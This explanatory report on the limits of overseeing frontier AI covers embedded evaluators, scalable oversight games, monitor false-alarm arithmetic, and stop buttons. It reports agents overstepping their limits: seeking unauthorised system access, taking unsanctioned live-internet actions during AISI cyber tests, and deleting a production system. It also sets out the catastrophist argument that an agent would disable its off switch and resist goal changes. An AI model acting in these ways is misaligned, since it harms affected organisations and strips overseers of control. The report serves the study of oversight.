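A developer's own staff can at least use all of this evidence, but an outside overseer has to work with what the developer shows it. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models before release through external interfaces, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They could send prompts and study the answers, but usually could not see how the company had trained the model or was using it internally. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks largely missed the risks from companies' internal use of unreleased models.

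O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days trying to gain unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every system in use, and prompting the model would not reveal those.

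In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. More than 100 researchers and practitioners, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out what these evaluators would need in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The evaluators should have the access of highly privileged staff, talk privately to employees, control what they write and have no other significant business with the company. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.

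The access that followed varies a good deal.

| Overseer | What it can see | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access to internal information | METR publishes its results |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
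| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| AISI | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Developers' agreement |
| European Commission | Documents, and models for its own evaluations | Legal powers since August 2026 |

Anthropic's arrangement is the closest to what the letter asks for. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Evaluators are to examine this information and publish reasoned conclusions. The public still can't see the evidence and has to trust the evaluator's judgement, but that is better than trusting the developer's.

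OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its evaluators also include the non-profit Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that project-specific access falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Regulators have less practical access than the best-placed evaluators. AISI depends on cooperation and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to impose requirements on developers. California relies on what companies write themselves. The European Commission can demand more, but it has to know what to ask for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their own risk management but, as Gomez and colleagues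 note, places no direct obligation on an outside assessor.

Even an evaluator working inside an AI company may be unable to publish what it learns. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

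## What if the system is more capable than its overseer?

Access to a model helps overseers only if they can understand what they find. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government take this ability for granted. They assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that the people who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds, so each can follow and judge what the other does. The assumption has always held because everyone involved has been human.

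### Secrets and gaps in ability

COMPAS is a statistical program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it only as advice and with written warnings, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The method isn't too advanced for people to understand, since COMPAS predicts hardly better than untrained volunteers. If a law forced the developer to disclose it, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it.

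Disclosure does less for frontier models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that an evaluator with a model's weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what it will do in use. Better interpretability tools might solve part of this problem. But an AI system might also reason in ways that people could not follow even with perfect tools, which Rost calls incomprehensibility. A patient reader can follow a 200-page court judgment because the judge thinks much as the reader does. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will reason in ways that people cannot follow, and Rost accepts that the argument would be much weaker if they don't.

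Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being better physicists than the people they inspect. Inspectors have nothing similar to count when they assess an AI's capabilities. A test can show that a model has a capability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one.

Rost proposes six criteria for judging any authority when there is a large gap in ability. The first paper applies them to an imagined superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. The second applies them to six existing arrangements, including four that oversee AI at the national level or above. One of these is medical device regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI.

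| Criterion | What it asks | FDA | EU AI Act | UK AISI | Companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can those affected understand and accept the reasons for decisions? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Does someone have to answer to a body that can impose consequences? | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can an outsider correct or stop the AI system? | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
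| Non-domination | Can those affected challenge a decision and get it changed? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does the lowest level that can do the job have the authority? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Does oversight survive the failure of one part? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

These ratings date from April 2026, before the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect. Corrigibility seems to depend more on how people design an institution than on how well they understand the AI. A regulator with the legal power to shut a system down can do so without knowing how the system works, though it still needs a reason. A gap in ability harms legitimacy and non-domination more, because people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

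A large gap could also make several checks fail at once. Rost's example is a central bank. It may explain its decisions badly, but one check makes up for another because the bank still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. If legislators could no longer tell good monetary policy from bad, they could not assess the explanations, question the bankers usefully or know when to replace them.

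Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses. In this small sample, the weakest institutions also oversee the most capable systems, so the ratings can't show whether weak institutions or capable systems cause the trouble. The FDA has been regulating since 1906, while the voluntary commitments began in 2023. Rost also considers the objection that an AI nobody can understand is bound to fail criteria from democratic theory, and replies that ordinary institutions get varied results on the same criteria. That is a fair defence of the criteria, but the verdict still follows almost directly from Rost's definition of superintelligence.

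### How a weaker judge might supervise a stronger system

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that people or weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. The simplest is to split up the task. Nobody can keep a million lines of code in mind, but AI assistants could each examine a small part, and others could combine their reports until a person had one page to read. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers train a new model to reproduce the judgements of such a team, then use copies of it as the assistants in the next round. Splitting up a task works badly when the danger comes from how the parts interact and no assistant sees enough of them to notice.

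Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. The judge may be unable to find the mistake in a long argument, but the opponent has a reason to point it out, and checking one disputed step is easier than checking all of them. The method depends on the debaters competing, because two systems that would both rather mislead the judge will not expose each other.

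A third approach is to build a chain of models. People use a model they trust to check one that is slightly more capable. If the second model passes, it checks a third, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would work.

They had language models play four games, each with an overseer, the "Guard", and an opponent trying to defeat it, the "Houdini". From the results they gave every model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

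*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the odds against the Guard are 10 to 1, so the Guard wins 1 game in 11. At 800 points, the Guard wins 1 in 101.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They worked out how fast skill in each role rose with general ability, and used the trends to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the strongest model were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

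| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among six players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

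The estimates assume the best number of links for each game, and success becomes less likely as the gap widens. Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions the researchers tried, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become more persuasive. The trend went the other way in Backdoor Code because the stronger Houdinis wrote more programs that worked, not because they were better at hiding flaws.

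Whether extra links help depends on which role is easier for models of equal general ability. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If neither role is easier, a single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point checks raises each check's success rate to 24%, but both have to succeed, so the chain works only 6% of the time.

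Now suppose the Guard's job is easier by 800 points and the gap in general ability is also 800 points. A single check succeeds half the time. With two checks, each succeeds 10 times in 11, so the chain works 83% of the time. With five, it works 88% of the time. Beyond five, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps. A long chain can therefore help only when the task favours the overseer.

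Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are much simpler than real oversight. They told the models to play the villain instead of training them to be hostile, and they tested links one at a time, although in a real chain an early mistake could affect every later step. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o, are far weaker than current ones. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for a superhuman system, but the study gives developers a way to compare oversight methods before relying on them.

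They also consider what happens if people have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If each attempt carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half at the seventh generation.

But a more capable opponent doesn't always have an advantage. To test their model of how skill grows, Engels and colleagues used a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who starts with 1 and then says 6, 11 and 16 will beat any opponent, however intelligent. Once AI models had found this strategy, further general ability stopped helping them. An overseer would benefit from turning its work into tasks like this, where modest skill is enough.

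### Is checking easier than doing?

Formal proof comes closest to that ideal. A mathematician or an AI system writes a statement in a precise language, then a proof in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof checker, a program small enough for engineers to verify, tests each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks this suits language models particularly well because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

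In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). It wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts spent months checking it. No one could read 13 million lines that carefully, but a reader who trusts the checker only needs to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem.

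The same method works for software. In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, indicates the scale of the work.

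The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the proofs show that the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. A library that returned the wrong answer could still pass.

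People therefore still have to decide what to prove. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to do this once for a whole class of tasks, so that the amount of verified work can grow without more human effort. The company reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification on one project, which translated proofs from one formal language to another. Success in that task is fairly easy to define, because the translation has to mean the same as the original. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, reports that the proofs were easier to write than the "trusted base", the definitions and assumptions that people have to get right themselves.

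Many of an overseer's questions have no such definition. Nobody can yet write a formal statement meaning "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon", because it would have to cover everything a user might ask and everything that might follow from the answer. An overseer who judges open-ended work often still has to rely on a report, which the system under review may have written.

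Suppose a model tries to invent a better way of training AI systems and reports a large gain. If people have already solved the same problem, an overseer can compare the two results to see whether the gain is exaggerated. With original research there is often nothing to compare, so the overseer might have to repeat the experiments, which would take about as much work as doing them the first time.

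Checking is therefore much easier than doing when people can state exactly what counts as success and a machine can test for it. Overseers could make more of their work checkable in this way, for example by requiring developers to prove that the software around a model enforces certain limits. Such a proof could show that an agent can't open a particular file, even if nobody understands the agent, but it wouldn't show whether the agent gives good advice.

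### AI progress and the pace of rules

Even an overseer that can judge today's models has to keep up with new ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the most detailed outside study of how fast a single company's models are improving, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on unreleased models.

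METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

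The result depends on METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

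METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, the pace could increase again as the models improve. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). That inference may be right, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

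The EU's AI Act shows how long a full set of rules can take. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal. Rost notes that the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones have repeatedly been late, and that the final deadlines have moved to late 2027.

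If a legislature began a similar law today and AI kept improving at twice the old pace, then by the time regulators could enforce the law, AI would have made as much progress as it used to make in more than ten years. At METR's lower figure of 1.4 times the old pace, it would be about seven and a half years. The AI Act is unusually broad and needed the agreement of many governments, so a narrower law could be quicker. But even if that law took only 18 months, the doubled pace would mean three years of progress at the old pace.

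Governments can move much faster when they already have the power to act, because the slow part is usually writing new law and the standards under it. In June 2026, a single order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models the same day. The White House accord of September set no binding rules, but companies took only about two months to agree on deadlines for hiring auditors.

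Regulators can save time by deciding in advance how to handle change. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device submit a plan that describes the modifications it expects to make and how it will test them. The maker can then make these changes without applying for new approval each time, but must apply again for changes outside the plan. Rost suggests a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which a developer and a regulator agree on capability thresholds, tests and the conditions for an outside review. This would spare the regulator from writing a new rule for each model. The tests would still have to work on models that can recognise when they are being tested.

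Anthropic already has thresholds, and its experience shows how an assessment can lag behind the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the company's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

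### Using AI to oversee AI

If models improve faster than people can assess them, overseers will probably have to give more of the work to AI. Developers already use one model to monitor another. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reviewed an agent's actions and flagged signs that it was pursuing a second, hidden task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent.

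An overseer therefore wants its monitor to be at least as capable as the system it watches, but AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves. They also have far more computing power to run them, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford stresses in a comment Mowshowitz quotes. A regulator that could buy only public models would be checking new systems with older ones. It could ask to use the company's best model instead, but it would then rely on a system it may not yet have judged.

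Using the same model as both worker and monitor creates a further problem. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If they are copies of one model, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second adds nothing. Two different models can also miss the same actions, especially if they were trained on similar data.

Rost's point about checks that fail together also applies here. Under the White House accord, a company's internal team, its outside auditor and its board are supposed to provide separate layers of oversight. If all three rely on summaries from the same AI monitor, one mistake in those summaries can mislead them all.

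People can still test a monitor by giving it cases to which they know the answer, but these tests become less informative as the work moves beyond what people can judge. They can also use models from different developers, and keep an older, weaker model that they have good reason to trust for the parts of the job it can handle. A national overseer that wanted to use these methods independently would need its own specialists and computing power, and a legal right to run companies' unreleased models on its own terms.

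## Can one overseer watch a billion users and their AI agents?

A central monitor has to work on billions of conversations. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, said that 1.2 billion people were using the company's products each week. In October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Requests are harder to count, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) estimates that 700 million users sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. These figures give little idea of how much agents do, because a single instruction can set off hundreds of actions.

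### Who holds the records

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log everything, but when another company builds an agent on that model, three parties each hold part of the record. The model's developer has the text that went in and out, the agent's maker knows which tools the agent can use, and the customer sees what happened to its own files and accounts.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the EU's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that it is hard to work out what went wrong after an incident involving an AI agent. The Act requires companies to report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to the AI system. But the cause may lie in the model, a tool, the customer's settings or some combination of them, and each company may hold only part of the evidence.

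States see very little of this traffic. The UK's AISI mainly examines models before release, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on developers' goodwill even for that. The European Commission receives incident reports and can demand documents, but neither lets it watch agents at work. A state that collected all of the traffic would hold the private conversations of a billion people, many of whom would reasonably fear that more than they fear AI.

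Outsiders can learn some things without access to the logs. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of trace that could reveal an AI system acting outside human control. Some are public, such as the conversations with AI systems that users post online. One project, the Loss of Control Observatory, has used these conversations to document hundreds of incidents.

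But many of the most informative traces are in companies' private logs, and Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outsiders see less as users move models from the cloud to their own machines. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, nobody else has any records.

### Twenty-four million false alarms

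No provider could hire enough people to read all its traffic, so a machine has to read it first. The numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose 1.2 billion people each send 20 requests a week, for a total of 24 billion, and one request in a million is dangerous. Suppose also that an automatic monitor catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The provider then receives 24,000 dangerous requests a week. The monitor flags 23,760 of them and misses 240. It also flags about 24 million harmless requests, so only about 1 flag in 1,000 marks a dangerous one. If a reviewer can handle 500 flags a week, at just under five minutes each, the provider needs about 48,000 reviewers.

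A second automatic check on the flagged requests could greatly reduce that number. Suppose it is right 99% of the time on both dangerous and harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. About 530 people could then review the remaining flags, about 9% of which would be real. The last row of the table shows what happens if the second check instead repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms and is right on 99% of the rest.

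| Checks | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23,760 | 24 million | 0.1% | 48,000 |
| Two, independent | 23,522 | 240,000 | 9% | 530 |
| Two, sharing half their false alarms | 23,522 | 12.1 million | 0.2% | 24,000 |

In practice, checks are seldom independent. If a nurse asks how much of a drug would be fatal, any monitor that reads only the text is likely to flag the question, and a human reviewer might too. A second check adds more if it uses different evidence, such as whether the account belongs to a hospital.

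The result also depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the share of real flags after a single check would rise to 9%, but the provider would have more than 26 million flags to deal with.

A provider can avoid most of this reviewing by letting the monitor block whatever it flags. In the example, a user who sends 20 harmless requests a week would be wrongly refused about once a year, which most people would tolerate. Closing accounts or calling the police over a single flag would be much worse, since about 999 in 1,000 of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's defences.

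A government could oversee this work without repeating it, by having an inspector send the monitor 1,000 requests already known to be dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% would miss about 10 of them, and one that catches 90% would miss about 100. The test's accuracy would depend on how well the inspector knows what real dangerous requests look like. Reading a random sample of the traffic would be nearly useless, because the 240 missed requests lie among almost 24 billion that the monitor let through. A sample of a million would have about a 99% chance of containing none of them.

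### What agents add

The trouble with an agent may lie in the whole course of a job rather than in any one step. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who asked, and lost money.

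Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The results improved a good deal in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were trivial, but an overseer who had relied on the system's performance at Anthropic would have badly misjudged how it would do at the Journal.

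Long jobs also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks each of an agent's actions separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, as in the earlier example. If a job takes 1,000 actions and the errors are independent, the monitor will wrongly flag at least one action in 63% of harmless jobs. A company that paused the agent at every flag would interrupt most of its long jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues note that close oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work by themselves.

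The speed of AI agents makes it harder for people to step in. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions in an hour, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 30 hours to review them. Agents can also direct other agents. If one starts ten and each of those starts ten more, a single instruction has put 111 agents to work. Software can help people follow what happened. UK AISI has released Transect, which helps evaluators trace an agent's work, decide which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the full record.

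People also become less careful as agents prove useful. Bollinger and colleagues found that operators read an agent's output less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over decisions without meaning to. This can happen without the agent evading anyone, and a monitor that watches only the agent will miss it.

### Stop buttons and rollbacks

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a "stop" button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will work well for agents. An automatic kill-switch shuts a system down when a specified event occurs, so its designers have to anticipate that event. An agent working in new situations may do harm in ways the designers didn't foresee.

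A rollback returns a system to an earlier state, so it works only if there is a safe state to return to. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make people forget an email they've already read. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. Engineers can rebuild a system like that, but they can't undo the disruption to customers.

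A provider can halt an agent that depends on its servers by refusing to answer the agent's next request. Knowing when to do so is harder, and stopping an agent halfway through a task, such as moving a company's database, can cause damage. A stop button is therefore most useful when engineers have already limited what the agent can do. They might let it work only on a copy of the database, or require a person to approve any payment.

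The Act also has gaps. Its duties on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and many agents won't count as high-risk. Providers must design oversight measures and explain them to customers, but according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act does not clearly oblige customers to implement them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk but does not discuss emergency stops for agents.

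### When an overseer's own agents went too far

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

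The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that their targets were real, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

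The delay in detection matters most for an overseer. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, even though it had specialist staff and only 122 runs to follow. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring eventually picked up unusual data transfers, and staff then ended every run within an hour.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By the start of October, it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and revised how it designs tests and their environments. It then resumed most of its testing.

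AISI calls the incident one of several across the sector in which agents being tested did things their operators had not intended. For example, OpenAI agents tried for several days to break into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Monitoring inside AI companies

These incidents happened during development and testing, before ordinary customers were involved. UK AISI wrote in October that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks now appear earlier, during development. Companies therefore have to watch their own agents as well as their customers'.

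OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its AI agents in layers. Probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews the agent's actions, and an investigative agent looks into suspicious cases. A further automated investigation follows before people respond. This is a practical way to handle the base-rate problem, since checks that use few resources can cover a great deal of traffic and leave fewer cases for those that use more. But if an early layer misses something, it may never reach the later ones. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic.

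Outside testers have examined these systems too. In METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has since closed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that a similar exercise at Anthropic also found weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

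The testers at OpenAI had three weeks, access to the company's code and monitor settings, and interviews with about a dozen staff. Part of their job was to estimate what fraction of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored. An overseer needs that fraction, as well as the monitor's accuracy, to estimate how much misbehaviour is caught. Suppose a monitor covers half of the activity and catches 99% of the misbehaviour there. It will catch about half of all misbehaviour if the misbehaviour is evenly spread, but almost none if nearly all of it happens in the unmonitored half.

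The public learns about model misbehaviour largely from what companies choose to disclose. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with them, sets out how OpenAI will investigate and disclose future cases, but it is voluntary. An outsider can't work out from six reports how often models misbehave, because a company that monitors its models better, or is more willing to publish, may report more cases than a company with worse models.

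### How scale can help an overseer

A large number of users also makes rare failures easier to find. Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in a million requests. A test of 1,000 runs before release would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. At 24 billion requests a week, the fault would appear about 24,000 times in the first week.

The provider still has to recognise these failures among all the rest. OpenAI describes a method that uses users' reactions. When a model fails to help, users often show it in what they write next, even if they haven't realised that anything went wrong. A reasoning model searches the conversation for such signs and identifies what the first model did wrong. This lets the company find problems its testers never thought to look for. The method should work better for bad advice than for misuse, because a user who gets help with a crime has no reason to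 be dissatisfied.

Once a provider has found a fault in a model, it can correct it for every user at once, because the model runs on the provider's own servers. A carmaker has to wait for owners to bring in their recalled cars. Running models centrally also makes them easier to stop, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June showed.

A few companies also carry most of the traffic. Bollinger and colleagues argue that as models do more of their reasoning while in use, a frontier agent must send every step through one of a few cloud providers. They call this "inference chokepoint" the most reliable place to detect a system acting outside human control, though they rate monitoring it as only moderately feasible. Because network traffic is normally encrypted, an outsider could see which servers an agent contacted and how often, but not what it asked them. The cloud providers can see more,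 but they don't currently monitor for AI safety risks, so Bollinger and colleagues want them to share data with independent monitors under formal arrangements.

Scale helps most with harms that are common enough to notice and small enough to repair. A provider can learn a lot from 24,000 pieces of bad advice and correct the model within days. But if a single request could help someone start a pandemic, the provider has to block it the first time.

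## Why do catastrophists think that oversight must fail?

Catastrophists expect that an overseer of very advanced AI would have to get everything important right the first time, against a system more capable than the overseer. The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability will not stop at the human level.
2. A very capable system with aims of its own will resist correction.
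3. An overseer that is slower and less able than the system will lose a contest with it.
4. One failure may be final.
5. Therefore, nobody can rely on oversight that begins after the system exists.

Modest doubts about each premise add up to a larger doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together a 41% chance. At 95% each, the figure is 81%. Experts' estimates differ even more. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) lists published estimates of the chance that losing control of AI leads to human extinction. They run from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, through 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (whose figure includes deliberate misuse), to over 95% for the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. These estimates are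 rough. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has given both 10% over 20 years and more than 50%.

### MIRI and the smarter adversary

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, an essay by their MIRI colleagues that both men reviewed, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

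MIRI sees no reason for AI to stall at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution can enlarge the brain. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. Later results support MIRI's premise, at least for tasks with clear answers. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, would have taken any human team far longer.

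Catastrophists argue that AI will resist correction because of the same persistence that makes an agent useful. To finish a long task in an unpredictable world, an agent has to keep working towards its goal and find ways around obstacles, which can include people. Suppose an agent will complete its task 90% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 81%. If it could disable the switch without otherwise affecting the task, that chance would rise to 90%, so a system that selects whatever action best serves the task would disable it, even with no fear of death. Such a system would also resist attempts to change its goal, because a new goal would make it less likely to complete the original task.

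MIRI compares such agents to the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. But Stockfish doesn't resist being closed, because it searches only for moves on the board. The argument applies only to a system that takes its own shutdown into account and puts the task above obedience. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that control over resources can help with many goals, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

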